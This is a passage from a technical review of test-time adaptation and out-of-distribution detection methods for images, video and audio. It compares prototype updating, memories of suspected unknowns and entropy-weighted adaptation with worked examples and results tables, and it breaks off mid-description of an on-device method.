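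The error can grow if the gate measures distance from the moving prototype. A gate with a limit of 9 units rejects ordinary swimmers at a distance of 10. If a few unusual swimmers get through and move the prototype 2 units toward the swimmers, the ordinary ones are now 8 units away and the gate admits them too. If half the admitted clips are swimmers from then on, the prototype ends up 5 units from the true mean.

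PROTON and the method of Hu, Peng and colleagues both avoid this loop because their gates use text scores that never change. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) similarly reports that step 3 worked better when inputs were assigned by their distance to the initial prototypes rather than the latest ones. But fixed rules still let in an unknown that gets a confident text score from the start.

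Das and colleagues tested one kind of contamination by sending features to the wrong queue. With 30% of the labels wrong, PROTON's average AUROC was 65.5%, compared with 71.2% normally and 57.6% for the text score. The 57.6% is the text score's average over all three kinds of image, although they describe these as covariate results. The misplaced features still came from the stream's usual mix, so this test is milder than one in which a queue fills with a single unknown class.

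### Known members that stay out

A stricter gate admits fewer swimmers, but it also excludes runners that are hard to classify. Suppose 70% of runners are on tracks, with features around 0, and 30% are on treadmills, with features around 10. The class mean is 3. If only the track runners pass the gate, the prototype stays at 0, and the treadmill runners remain as far from it as the swimmers in the earlier example. Adding more treadmill clips doesn't help, because none of them reach the update step.

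Lowering the gate helps only if the detector gives treadmill runners higher confidence than swimmers. *TINS* (2026) warns that difficult known inputs are easy to confuse with unknowns, and tries to keep them from distorting what its detector learns about unknowns. For a varied class, accepting more known inputs therefore requires a lower gate, but keeping unknowns out requires a higher one.

Selective updates also make a class look more compact than it is. If the features follow a normal distribution and the gate admits only those within one standard deviation of the mean, the admitted features have a standard deviation of 0.54 times the true value. A detector that uses this estimate to set a limit of 1.96 standard deviations would accept 71% of the class instead of 95%. If the gate also uses the new estimate, the estimate shrinks further with each round of updates.

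Several prototypes per class could reduce the problem. *Adapt-As-You-Walk Through the Clouds* (2025) describes such a method for 3D data. The first few inputs assigned to a class each start a new prototype. Each later input moves the closest prototype, and inputs classified with more confidence move it further. A treadmill prototype could form this way only if a treadmill clip is among the first few inputs. If those inputs all show tracks, later treadmill clips move a track prototype instead.

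The published tests don't show how serious this exclusion is. Raising PROTON's gate from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered AUROC on the wide-field images only slightly, from 66.3% to 65.5%. But Das and colleagues don't report which known images the stricter gate left out, and losing one rare kind of image would barely change AUROC.

### Input order and class balance

The order of the inputs made little difference in the image tests. On ImageNet, the method of Hu, Peng and colleagues had an average FPR95 of 12.8% with known and unknown images shuffled together, 13.3% with all the known images first and 13.8% with all the unknown ones first. When the four unknown datasets arrived one after another, the average ranged from 12.6% to 13.5%. PROTON's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.8 points over five random orders.

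The share of known images matters more. When it dropped from 90% to 10%, PROTON's AUROC fell from 63.2% to 55.1% on the other eye diseases, close to the text score's 53.9%, and from 67.4% to 50.9% on the wide-field images.

Neither set of tests covers known classes that arrive one at a time, as they would if a camera recorded an hour of running and then an hour of eating. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with batches that each contain a single class. Its method, UAPA, averages the accepted features from ten batches and gives that average a weight of 0.1 in the prototype. It also uses the prototypes to guide changes to some of the network's weights. With single-class batches of small ImageNet pictures, classification accuracy was 23.3%, compared with 28.5% for mixed batches. AUROC was about 53% in both cases,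 so detection was too weak to show any effect of order.

UAPA's other results also depend heavily on the kind of unknown. The known images in these tests have heavy artificial corruption but still count as known. FPR95 was 13.6% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, but 88.0% when the unknowns were held-out classes from the CIFAR datasets. Removing the prototype updates raised the average FPR95 in the house-number tests from 20.6% to 39.9%. Hu, Bian and colleagues prove that an update never turns a prototype away from the mean of the collected features, but point out that this mean may not be the true class centre.

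Rare classes cause a different problem for each method. PROTON waits until every class has five features, and no class benefits before then. If one class supplies one in 1,000 accepted inputs, the wait is about 5,000 accepted inputs. Hu, Peng and colleagues use one count n for all classes, so a class that first appears after 10,000 accepted images starts with update steps a hundredth the size of the initial steps, even though its prototype has had no examples of its own.

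### Video, sound and motion

No published study appears to have tested whether updating known-class prototypes while the detector runs helps it reject unknown classes in video, audio or motion data. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) adapts action recognition during use, but it changes network weights rather than prototypes, and its main tests contain only known classes. Three other studies update stored examples or class statistics, and each covers part of the problem.

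*Learning Memory-guided Normality for Anomaly Detection* (Park, Noh and Ham, 2020) keeps ten prototypes of normal video scenes, because one can't represent every form of normal activity. Its network predicts each frame from the previous four and updates the prototypes only if the prediction error is low. On surveillance video of a walkway, where bicycles and vehicles are abnormal, AUROC was 97.0% with this rule and 96.0% without it. A version that reconstructs frames instead of predicting them gained more, from 87.1% to 90.2%. These results support keeping abnormal frames out of the updates, but they come from only 12 test videos. The method has no separate action classes, so the results don't show what happens when an unknown action is used to update the prototype of a similar known one.

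*Boosting Skeleton-based Zero-Shot Action Recognition with Training-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that stores up to eight test sequences per class and compares new sequences with them. The network is given the names of these actions but has no training examples of them. On five such actions from NTU-RGB+D 60, the stored sequences raised the accuracy of one network from 82.4% to 89.4%. When a class is full, a new sequence replaces the one with the least confident prediction, but only if its own prediction is more confident. After 800 sequences have been labelled "running", the store therefore holds the 1% with the most confident predictions and probably leaves out unusual runners. The method assigns every sequence to a named class, so it never rejects one as unknown.

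*EMO-TTA* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) updates the mean of each emotion and a shared covariance after every speech clip. It weights each clip by exp(−4.5H), where H is the entropy of the clip's predicted probabilities. A completely certain clip has a weight of 1, while one split evenly between two emotions has a weight of about 0.04.

Average accuracy on three speech datasets rose from 29.1% to 40.1%. It was 38.4% with fixed means and 33.6% with a fixed covariance, so learning the spread of the features mattered more than moving the prototypes. PROTON and the method of Hu, Peng and colleagues update only the prototypes. For a varied class, updating the spread as well might reduce false alarms, but it could also cause the detector to accept more unknown inputs as known. Shi and colleagues measured only accuracy on known emotions, so their results can't show whether this happens.

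## Can a detector learn from the unknowns it meets?

A detector can also leave its known-class prototypes fixed and store the features of likely unknowns, then lower the scores of later inputs that resemble them. Suppose an underwater clip of a swimmer looks nothing like the known actions, while a poolside clip of another swimmer scores fairly high for "running". If the two clips have similar features, storing those of the first helps the detector reject the second.

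*AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) ties such a memory to text. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares images with words unrelated to the known classes, as Hu, Peng and colleagues do in their gate. These words may describe the actual unknowns poorly, so *AdaNeg* attaches a memory to each word and fills it with likely unknown images during use. It still needs the word list and a model that handles text. More recent methods create new text during use. *ANTS* has a multimodal language model describe suspected unknown images, and *TTL* (2026) learns text about unknowns from the incoming images and filters out noisy entries.

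### OODD: a queue of suspects

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, need no text. Before use, their method takes four random crops of each training image and keeps the one that the classifier labels most confidently. It then drops the less confident half of these crops in each class and stores the features of the rest as known examples. For each batch of new inputs, OODD:

1. finds each input's similarity to its k-th most similar known example, s_in
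2. offers the input's feature to a queue that holds the lowest values of s_in so far; if the queue is full, the new feature replaces the one with the highest s_in, provided its own is lower
3. finds each input's similarity to the fifth most similar feature in the memory, s_out
4. computes the score S = s_in − s_out.

Suppose a swimmer has an s_in of 0.7 and a runner has 0.9. If the memory contains nothing like either, s_out might be 0.2 for both, which gives scores of 0.5 and 0.7. Once the memory holds five similar swimmers, s_out might rise to 0.8 for the swimmer and 0.6 for the runner. The scores become −0.1 and 0.3, so the gap between them doubles.

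An empty memory gives unstable scores, so OODD starts with artificial outliers, which are crops of training images that the classifier labels with low confidence. Some fill the queue until real inputs replace them, and the rest stay in the memory permanently.

Step 2 uses only the fixed known examples, so a mistake in the memory can't affect what enters later. But the way those examples are chosen may work poorly for a varied class. If the classifier is less confident about treadmill runners than about track runners, dropping the less confident half removes many of the treadmill examples. New treadmill runners then get a lower s_in and are more likely to enter the queue of suspected unknowns.

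### DynProto: a cache for each class

Unknown images that a classifier assigns to the same class tend to look more like one another than like real members of that class. *DCAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first used this pattern to lower the logits of inputs that resemble stored, uncertain ones. DynProto, by much the same group, builds on the same pattern and turns the stored features into prototypes.

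The detector keeps a cache of up to 30 features for each known class. When it suspects that a sample is unknown, it adds the sample's feature to the cache for the predicted class, replacing the oldest feature if the cache is full. A clustering algorithm, BIRCH, groups the features in each cache, and the mean of each group becomes an unknown prototype. For example, the "running" cache might produce one prototype for swimmers and another for cyclists.

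If p_c are the fixed prototypes of the known classes and u_j the unknown prototypes, the score of a feature h is

S(x) = A / (A + K·B), with A = Σ_c exp(cos(h, p_c)/τ) and B = Σ_j exp(cos(h, u_j)/τ).

Wu and colleagues set K to 5, which gives the unknown side more weight.

Suppose τ = 0.1, the known classes are running and eating, and the memory holds one unknown prototype, for cycling. A clip of someone swimming has similarities of 0.7 to running, 0.3 to eating and 0.2 to cycling. Then A is exp(7) + exp(3) ≈ 1,117 and K·B is 5·exp(2) ≈ 37, so the score is 0.97 and the detector would probably accept the clip. If a swimming prototype with a similarity of 0.8 to the clip is added to the memory, K·B rises to about 14,942 and the score falls to 0.07.

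The new prototype also affects clips of running. A running clip with similarities of 0.9 to running, 0.3 to eating and 0.2 to cycling scores 0.995 at first. If its similarity to the swimming prototype is 0.6, the score falls to 0.80, and a threshold of 0.9 chosen at the start would reject the clip. This problem may not show up in FPR95, because the FPR95 threshold is set from the test scores.

For the first five batches (2,560 inputs), DynProto uses the score from an ordinary detector, which is the highest softmax probability or, for a vision-language model, the text score. It stores any input that scores below the 5th percentile of the training scores. After that, it uses its own score and sets a new threshold for each batch. The threshold splits the batch's scores into two groups so that scores vary as little as possible within each group, and the inputs in the lower group go into the caches.

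### Results on near and far unknowns

All these results are for still images, and "near" and "far" follow the image definitions. The first table compares OODD with the plain k-nearest-neighbours score by FPR95, in percent.

| Known data | Near, k-nearest neighbours | Near, OODD | Far, k-nearest neighbours | Far, OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 | 57.0 | 53.7 | 24.7 |
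| ImageNet, 200 classes | 60.2 | 53.7 | 27.3 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 70.9 | 71.4 | 34.1 | 27.6 |

OODD improves detection of far unknowns on all four datasets, but its results on near unknowns are mixed. On 200 ImageNet classes, the queue alone provides nearly all the benefit. It lowers FPR95 from 60.6% to 53.9% on near unknowns and from 30.4% to 21.5% on far ones, while the complete method reaches 53.7% and 20.9%. Using the permanent artificial outliers without the queue raises FPR95 on far unknowns to 37.1%.

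DynProto's gains are larger, particularly on near unknowns. The next table shows Wu and colleagues' ImageNet results, averaged over two near and four far datasets. CLIP is a vision-language model.

| Network | Method | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Maximum softmax probability | 80.2% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Softmax with DCAC | 72.5% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50 | OODD | 71.4% | 29.8% |
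| ResNet-50 | DynProto | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| CLIP | Text score | 84.7% | 42.6% |
| CLIP | Fixed negative words | 77.8% | 25.4% |
| CLIP | AdaNeg | 67.5% | 18.9% |
| CLIP | DynProto | 44.3% | 9.5% |

Storing suspected unknowns accounts for most of this improvement. With CLIP, using every cached feature as its own prototype lowers FPR95 to 48.1% on near unknowns and 9.8% on far ones. Clustering the features lowers it by another 3.8 and 0.3 points, respectively.

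The near result may not carry over to video. The main tests mix the known images with one unknown dataset at a time, so the memory can pick up anything that dataset's images have in common, including effects of how they were collected. In the video benchmarks, near unknowns come from the same dataset as the known clips, so most of these cues are missing. Wu and colleagues tested DCAC with the actions in UCF101 as the known classes, and FPR95 fell from 23.3% to 18.2%. But the unknowns were image datasets of nature, scenes and textures, so this doesn't show that the method can recognise a new action as unknown.

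### Starting and refreshing the memory

The memory's initial contents matter less than one might expect, unless they include the right unknowns. The table shows FPR95 on ImageNet. The DynProto column averages over near and far unknowns, while the other two cover only far unknowns.

| Initial memory | OODD | DCAC | DynProto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 28.8% | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| Low-confidence crops of known images | 27.6% | 25.8% | 22.5% |
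| Unknowns from a different dataset | – | 24.7% | 21.8% |
| Examples of the unknowns in the test | 23.5% | 21.5% | 16.9% |

Only the last option helps much, and an operator who already had those examples could train a detector on them. The cropped images help OODD slightly but hurt DCAC and DynProto, probably because the crops still show parts of known objects. Averages over a whole test also hide how a detector performs early on. When Yang and colleagues mixed 10,000 known images with 100 unknown ones, OODD's AUROC over the first few batches fluctuated most when the memory started empty and least when it started with crops.

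The rule for replacing old features matters when the kind of unknown changes. OODD keeps the features with the lowest s_in regardless of age, so early unknowns can stay in the queue long after they stop appearing. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, photographs of house numbers had an FPR95 of 8.1% when they came first in a sequence of three unknown datasets, 17.8% when second and 18.7% when third. All three are much better than the 51.8% without the memory.

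DynProto and DCAC drop the oldest feature instead, which worked better than replacement by score in their tests with changing unknowns. However, this also removes features of unknowns that return only occasionally. In the DCAC tests, a separate cache for each class also worked better than one large shared cache. With separate caches, a large number of landscape photographs, for example, can fill only the caches of the few classes they resemble.

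### Known inputs in the memory

If the detector stores a treadmill runner in its memory as a suspected unknown, it becomes more likely to reject the next one. With the numbers from the earlier DynProto example, a treadmill clip with a similarity of 0.7 to the running prototype scores 0.97. Once the memory also holds a treadmill prototype with a similarity of 0.8 to the clip, the score falls to 0.07.

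DynProto's start-up rule stores some known inputs by design, because 5% of the training images score below its cutoff, the 5th percentile. If one input in 501 is unknown and new known images score like the training images, the first 2,560 inputs contain about 5 unknown images, but the rule stores about 128 known ones. When a known class is varied, the stored inputs are likely to include many of its rarer forms.

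The moving threshold has a similar weakness, because it can split a batch that contains no unknowns. Suppose a batch has three track runners scoring 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and two treadmill runners scoring 0.90 and 0.91. The split that leaves the least variation within each group puts the treadmill runners in the lower group, so both go into the memory despite their high scores.

Wu and colleagues measured how detection changes as unknowns become rarer, using ImageNet as the known data and texture photographs as the unknown data. The figures are FPR95 percentages.

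| Known images per unknown image | Fixed negative words | DynProto | DynProto with added noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 44.1 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 43.8 | 29.2 | 25.4 |
| 500 | 44.4 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

At 500 to 1, DynProto is worse than both the fixed words and the text score it starts from, which has an FPR95 of 58.4% on these textures. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to the small variety of unknowns in the caches. Contamination of the memory by known images probably also explains much of it, because adding images of random noise to the test cut FPR95 from 67.0% to 39.0%. Noise images provide little information about textures, but their very low scores pull the moving threshold down, which keeps more known images out of the memory.

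*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured the contamination directly in 96 set-ups with features from images, text and documents. The detector stores a fixed share of every batch as suspected unknowns, so even a batch with only known inputs adds to the memory. When unknowns made up at most 10% of the inputs and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the memory was known inputs. AUROC was 16.3 points lower on average than without the memory, and 11.4 points lower in a repeat with new random seeds.

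Let ρ be the share of known inputs in the memory. The share of known inputs among newly stored inputs closely followed a straight line, a + bρ. The memory's composition stops changing when the two shares are equal, which gives ρ = a/(1 − b). The last column applies that formula to Balachandran's estimates.

| Unknown share of inputs | a | b | Long-run share of known inputs in the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
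| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When unknowns are rare, a is large, so known inputs fill the memory whatever it already contains. When unknowns are more common, b matters more. Known inputs already in the memory make similar known inputs look unknown, so those get added too.

Balachandran calls this detector "OODD-style", but OODD's memory doesn't affect which inputs it stores next, and its queue keeps the least familiar inputs instead of the newest. DynProto is closer to the tested detector because, after the start-up phase, it selects inputs with a score that depends on the memory. The results are therefore a stronger warning about DynProto than about OODD, although the tests included neither method.

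None of these studies reports which known inputs enter the memory, so it is unclear how often a detector stores a rare form of a varied class and then rejects later examples of it. This would be fairly easy to measure on a dataset that labels the variants, such as treadmill and track. Researchers could count how many clips of each variant enter the memory and compare each variant's rejection rate with and without the memory.

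### Keeping known inputs out

*TINS* learns a text vector for each suspected unknown image while pushing it away from the known-class prototypes. It stores the vector only if every class prototype is more similar to that class's name than to the vector. It also averages scores over groups of stored vectors, so that scores don't all fall as the memory grows. With ImageNet as the known data, its FPR95 averaged 6.7% on four sets of far unknowns, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method.

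This filter may be less useful for a varied class because it relies on one mean per class. A treadmill runner far from the mean of the running class can pass the filter and enter the memory, while a swimmer close to that mean stays out.

Balachandran instead stores an input in memory only if it looks more unusual than about 99.4% of a fixed reserve of known examples. Known inputs never made up more than about 11% of the memory in the main tests, but the memory did not measurably improve detection, and the median gain was zero. This is hard to reconcile with DynProto's large gains, though the two studies used different features, scores and mixtures of inputs.

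Without labels, no rule can fully solve the problem. Suppose the most unusual 10% of runners are on treadmills. In one gym, treadmill runners become more common and make up 14.5% of clips. In another, the runners stay the same, but 5% of all clips show a new action whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the treadmill runners, so unusual clips make up 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% of the total. The distribution of scores is then identical in both gyms.

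A detector that can reject at most 10% of runners in the first gym can flag at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of these unusual clips, so it catches at most 69% of the new action in the second gym. Balachandran proves this limit for the general case. It applies to detectors that use only the scores, so a better feature or a few labels could still separate the two groups.

### Single events and continuous video

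A memory of inputs flagged as unknown helps if the real unknowns recur, resemble one another and outnumber the known inputs stored by mistake. An event that happens once, such as a person collapsing in the gym, doesn't meet these conditions. OODD compares each input with the fifth most similar feature in its memory, so one stored clip of the event has no direct effect.

A memory of other unknowns can even make such an event harder to detect. In the OODD example, the runner's score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 after swimmers entered the memory. A clip of the collapse with an s_in of 0.6 and an s_out of 0.2 would score 0.4. It would rank above the runner because it doesn't resemble a swimmer, even though the runner is more similar to the known examples.

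DynProto treats a single event differently because its algorithm, as printed, updates the caches and prototypes before computing the final score. A newly stored clip is therefore compared with a prototype that includes it. If the clip forms its own cluster, the similarity is 1 and the score is very low. Storing the clip then practically guarantees its rejection, whether it shows a collapse or an unusual runner.

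Continuous video does provide similar clips, but mostly of the same event. If a recording is cut into two-second clips, one swimmer in view for a minute provides 30 similar clips, enough to fill the "running" cache. This could help the detector keep rejecting that swimmer. But one treadmill runner could fill the cache in the same way, and a minute of other suspect clips would then replace all of those.

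Large batches also mean long waits. A batch of 512 two-second clips covers about 17 minutes, so DynProto's five start-up batches cover about 85 minutes. Smaller batches would shorten the wait but provide fewer scores for setting the moving threshold, and in continuous video a small batch may contain only one activity. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises adaptation research more generally for treating streams as unordered collections, and reports gains from using the order of inputs, including for human activity recorded by wearable sensors.

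## What has adaptation during use achieved on video and sound?

Known classes and their recording conditions can change at the same time as unknown actions appear. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-Aware Optimization* (Dong, Chatzi and Fink, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this combined problem. In one test, a network trained on human clips of seven actions from HAC had to distinguish cartoon figures performing the same actions from unknown clips taken from EPIC-Kitchens. Its AUROC was 22.5%, so it usually scored a kitchen clip as more likely than a cartoon clip to show a known action.

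The main methods for video change some of the network's weights, whereas most methods in the two preceding sections keep the network fixed and store prototypes or examples.

### Lowering entropy on every clip

Tent, from 2021, adapts a network by making its predictions more confident. For each batch of unlabelled inputs, it computes the entropy of the class probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c,

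and adjusts some of the weights to lower it. If every input belongs to a known class, this often improves accuracy, because the most probable class is usually the right one. A swimming clip has no right class, so Tent only makes the network surer of a wrong one.

An example with two known classes shows why confidence on unknown clips catches up with confidence on known ones. If the larger probability is p and the gap between the logits is d, entropy falls at a rate of d·p(1 − p) as the gap widens. That rate is 0.045 for a known clip of a runner with a probability of 0.99, and 0.22 for an unknown clip of a swimmer labelled "eating" with a probability of 0.80. Minimizing entropy therefore pushes the swimmer's logits apart about five times as strongly, while the runner's probability has almost no room to rise.

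The two clips also share the network's weights, so an update for one affects the other. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*. Lowering entropy on images presumed to belong to known classes lengthened the feature vectors of both known and unknown images. Longer feature vectors produce larger logits, so confidence rose without separating the two groups.

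On corrupted Kinetics clips, Tent raised accuracy on known actions from 53.0% to 61.9% but lowered AUROC from 64.8% to 54.4%, so checking accuracy alone would have made the adaptation look successful.

### A weight that changes sign

Dong and colleagues propose Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization (AEO), which lowers entropy for confident clips and raises it for uncertain ones. It first divides the entropy by log C, its maximum for C classes, to get a value H̄ between 0 and 1. The weight and the loss for a clip are

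W = tanh(4·(H̄ − 0.8)) and L = −W·H̄.

Training lowers the entropy when the weight is negative and raises it when the weight is positive. The table shows how this works for three clips when the known classes are running, skipping and eating.

| Clip | Probabilities | H̄ | W | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.95 | strong push down |
| Borderline | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.07 | almost none |
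| Uncertain | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.63 | push up |

Because H̄ is at most 1, the weight can't rise above 0.66, but it can fall almost to −1. AEO therefore weights confident clips more strongly than uncertain ones.

The last column assumes the software treats W as a fixed number when computing the update, which the printed formulas don't specify. If the update also accounted for how W changes with entropy, the effective cutoff would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53. The update would then push the borderline clip strongly towards higher entropy, whereas Dong and colleagues intend to leave it alone. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to check how their software treats W.

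AEO applies the same weight, W, to the disagreement between modalities, which Agree-to-Disagree (A2D) uses as a signal in training. If D is the L1 distance between the video and sound predictions, the extra loss is −W·D. This pushes the two predictions together on confident clips and apart on uncertain ones. Another term applies W to the entropy of each modality's prediction, and a final term rewards batches whose predictions cover many classes. Each added term counts a tenth as much as the main loss.

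The method changes the last layer of each extractor and the final classifier. It stores no class prototypes or earlier clips, so anything it learns during use stays in those weights. The detector then scores each clip by its maximum softmax probability.

### Results under new conditions

The benchmark covers action recognition and the labelling of driving scenes from camera and laser-scanner data. Action recognition has three tests. In the EPIC-Kitchens test, the network learns eight actions in one kitchen and is tested on them in another, with HAC clips as unknowns. In the HAC test, it is trained and tested on different groups among humans, animals and cartoons, with kitchen clips as unknowns. In the Kinetics test, it learns 100 actions from clean clips and is tested on the same actions with heavily corrupted picture and sound, such as a blurred image with wind noise. The unknowns are HAC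 clips with the same corruption, so the detector can't identify them by the corruption alone.

The table gives average results for video and sound, in percent. UniEnt lowers entropy for inputs presumed known and raises it for those presumed unknown. READ, a method for several modalities, focuses on confident predictions.

| Method | EPIC-Kitchens accuracy | EPIC-Kitchens FPR95 | HAC accuracy | HAC FPR95 | Kinetics accuracy | Kinetics FPR95 |
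|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.0 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 78.2 | 53.0 | 76.7 |
| Tent | 47.1 | 92.8 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 61.9 | 92.4 |
| UniEnt | 49.9 | 66.1 | 59.3 | 75.6 | 62.4 | 68.6 |
| READ | 51.3 | 77.7 | 58.8 | 72.8 | 64.5 | 56.2 |
| AEO | 50.9 | 48.7 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 63.9 | 54.1 |

AEO has the lowest average FPR95 on all three datasets, but its lead over the best other method ranges from 17 points on the kitchen clips to 2 on Kinetics. Its gains also vary within a dataset. It cut FPR95 from 80.8% to 21.5% in the move from the first kitchen to the third, but only from 89.1% to 79.5% in the move from the third to the second. In the test with humans and cartoons, it raised AUROC from 22.5% to 57.0%, which is still close to chance.

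Sound didn't add much. On HAC, AEO's FPR95 was 65.8% with video and flow and 66.9% with sound as well.

This paper defines FPR95 as the false positive rate of unknown samples at a true positive rate of 95% "for unknown samples", but unknown samples can't be both the positives and the false positives. The most likely explanation is that the second "unknown" should be "known", which would match MultiOOD. However, Dong and colleagues also recommend the measure for outlier detection because it requires high recall, which suggests that they may count unknowns as positives. Comparisons within the table are safe if every row uses the same convention, but comparisons with figures from other papers are less safe.

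Nearly all the improvement comes from the entropy weight. Without any of the terms for separate modalities, FPR95 was 50.1% on the kitchen clips, 67.6% on HAC and 55.4% on Kinetics, at most 1.5 points worse than the full method. On HAC, adding only the term that pushes the modalities' predictions to agree or disagree lowered FPR95 by 0.1 points. That change is well within the variation between runs. When Zhao and colleagues repeated AEO on four of the HAC shifts, its FPR95 was 1.5 to 7.2 points lower than in the original paper.

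All the unknowns in these action tests come from another dataset, so the tests are far-OOD. They don't show whether AEO can separate a new kitchen action from a known one filmed in a new kitchen.

### Long runs and successive changes

A camera may run for months, so small errors in the weights can build up. Dong and colleagues tested for this by passing the same HAC clips through the network ten times, and by changing the conditions several times without resetting the weights. The figures are percentages.

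| Test | AEO accuracy | AEO FPR95 | READ accuracy | READ FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAC, one shift at a time | 59.5 | 66.8 | 58.8 | 72.8 |
| HAC, ten passes | 56.8 | 50.5 | 53.8 | 77.1 |
| HAC, two shifts in a row | 60.1 | 60.4 | 57.8 | 73.5 |
| Kinetics, one corruption at a time | 63.9 | 54.1 | 64.5 | 56.2 |
| Kinetics, six corruptions in a row | 58.7 | 42.6 | 61.1 | 48.3 |

AEO's detection keeps improving, while Tent's FPR95 on HAC reaches 97.0% after ten passes. But AEO loses accuracy in two of the three long tests. On the last corruption in the Kinetics sequence, it labelled 28.2% of known clips correctly, compared with 40.8% when it adapted to that corruption alone. READ's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% to 30.9%, so AEO's treatment of uncertain clips is probably not the only cause.

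Ten passes over the same clips also make the detection test easier than real use, where a camera would keep recording new clips. The network processes each unknown clip ten times and may learn to recognise kitchen footage in particular.

Results for the first corruption in the sequence should match those from the separate tests, because no earlier corruption has affected the weights. They do match for the other methods, but AEO's FPR95 is 57.7% in one table and 54.4% in the other. The difference may come from different settings or from variation between runs.

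### Known clips above the cutoff

AEO cannot distinguish an unusual runner from a swimmer if its predictions for both are uncertain. Suppose a treadmill clip gets probabilities of 0.5 for running, 0.3 for skipping and 0.2 for eating. Its H̄ is 0.94 and its weight is 0.50, so AEO makes the prediction less certain and pushes the modalities' predictions apart. The next treadmill clip is then likely to score lower, even though treadmill running belongs to a known class.

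Such mistakes are common on corrupted images. Zhao and colleagues used the true answers to choose the entropy cutoff that best separated known from unknown images. Even this cutoff sorted only 76.0% of images correctly with CIFAR-10 as the known data, and 67.1% with ImageNet. Any method that lowers entropy on one side of a cutoff and raises it on the other will therefore move the entropy of many inputs in the wrong direction.

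The number of classes changes which mistakes AEO makes. A clip reaches the cutoff of 0.8 when its probabilities are as spread out as an even split over C^0.8 classes, which is about 5 of the 7 classes on HAC but about 40 of the 100 on Kinetics. If an unknown Kinetics clip has its probability split evenly between five classes, its H̄ is 0.35 and its weight is −0.95, so AEO makes the model more confident about it, just as Tent would. This helps keep unusual known clips that resemble a few other classes from being treated as unknown, but it also lets similar unknown clips pass as known. It may also be one reason why AEO barely beats READ on Kinetics.

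Raising entropy is riskier when unknowns are rare, because more of the uncertain inputs then belong to known classes. AEO's main tests use batches of 64 clips, half of them unknown. In a separate test, the unknown share ranged from 20% to 80%, and AEO did better than the other methods at every share. That test is hard to interpret because the unadapted network scored 57.7 when half the clips were unknown but about 20 at both extremes. The score combines accuracy, AUROC and FPR95, none of which should depend much on the share of unknowns if the network is fixed, so something else must have differed between the mixes.

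Zhao and colleagues also tested image networks on data with no unknowns. On corrupted ImageNet images, Tent was 45.9% accurate, compared with 44.5% when UniEnt was added and 40.0% for a variant of UniEnt. No equivalent test appears to exist for AEO on video, although a camera could easily record for hours without capturing an unknown action.

### Smaller features instead of higher entropy

Zhao and colleagues' method, ROSETTA, shrinks the features of inputs it classifies as unknown, which lowers their logits, instead of raising their entropy. For inputs it classifies as known, it still lowers entropy but adds the loss 1 − cos(h, μ_c), where h is the feature and μ_c is a running average of the features assigned to class c. This loss turns h towards μ_c, so confidence can grow without the feature becoming longer.

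They applied these losses within AEO on four HAC shifts, using video and sound. The figures are FPR95 percentages.

| Shift | AEO, original | AEO, re-run | ROSETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans to animals | 67.1 | 61.9 | 58.4 |
| Humans to cartoons | 89.7 | 82.5 | 80.8 |
| Cartoons to animals | 62.1 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| Cartoons to humans | 61.3 | 58.5 | 47.6 |

ROSETTA improves on the re-run by 4.9 points on average, with equal or slightly higher accuracy. The re-run differs from the original by 4.2 points, so only the gain on cartoons to humans is clearly larger than that difference. UniEnt did better than ROSETTA on cartoons to animals, at 54.5%. The extra losses made each batch only slightly slower, at 2.52 seconds compared with 2.29 for AEO.

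This video experiment tests a method that moves class prototypes during use, but it doesn't isolate the prototypes' effect. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, adding the prototype loss to a version of Tent barely changed AUROC (from 86.1% to 86.0%), while shrinking the features of suspected unknowns raised it to 91.8%. If the same holds for video, most of the gain in detection comes from shrinking those features.

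Hu and colleagues have published tests of UAPA, another recent method for the combined problem, only on corrupted images. Rafi, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Unknown for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* that adaptation should use unknown inputs instead of discarding them. AEO already does this by raising their entropy.

### Classifier weights from the cloud

AEO has to compute gradients during use, which a small camera may not have the power to do. SecDOOD, which Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Secure On-Device Video OOD Detection Without Backpropagation*, introduced, moves this work to a server. The server trains a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. In use:

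1. The device computes features with a fixed video extractor.
2. It encrypts the half of the feature channels that matter most and sets the rest to zero.
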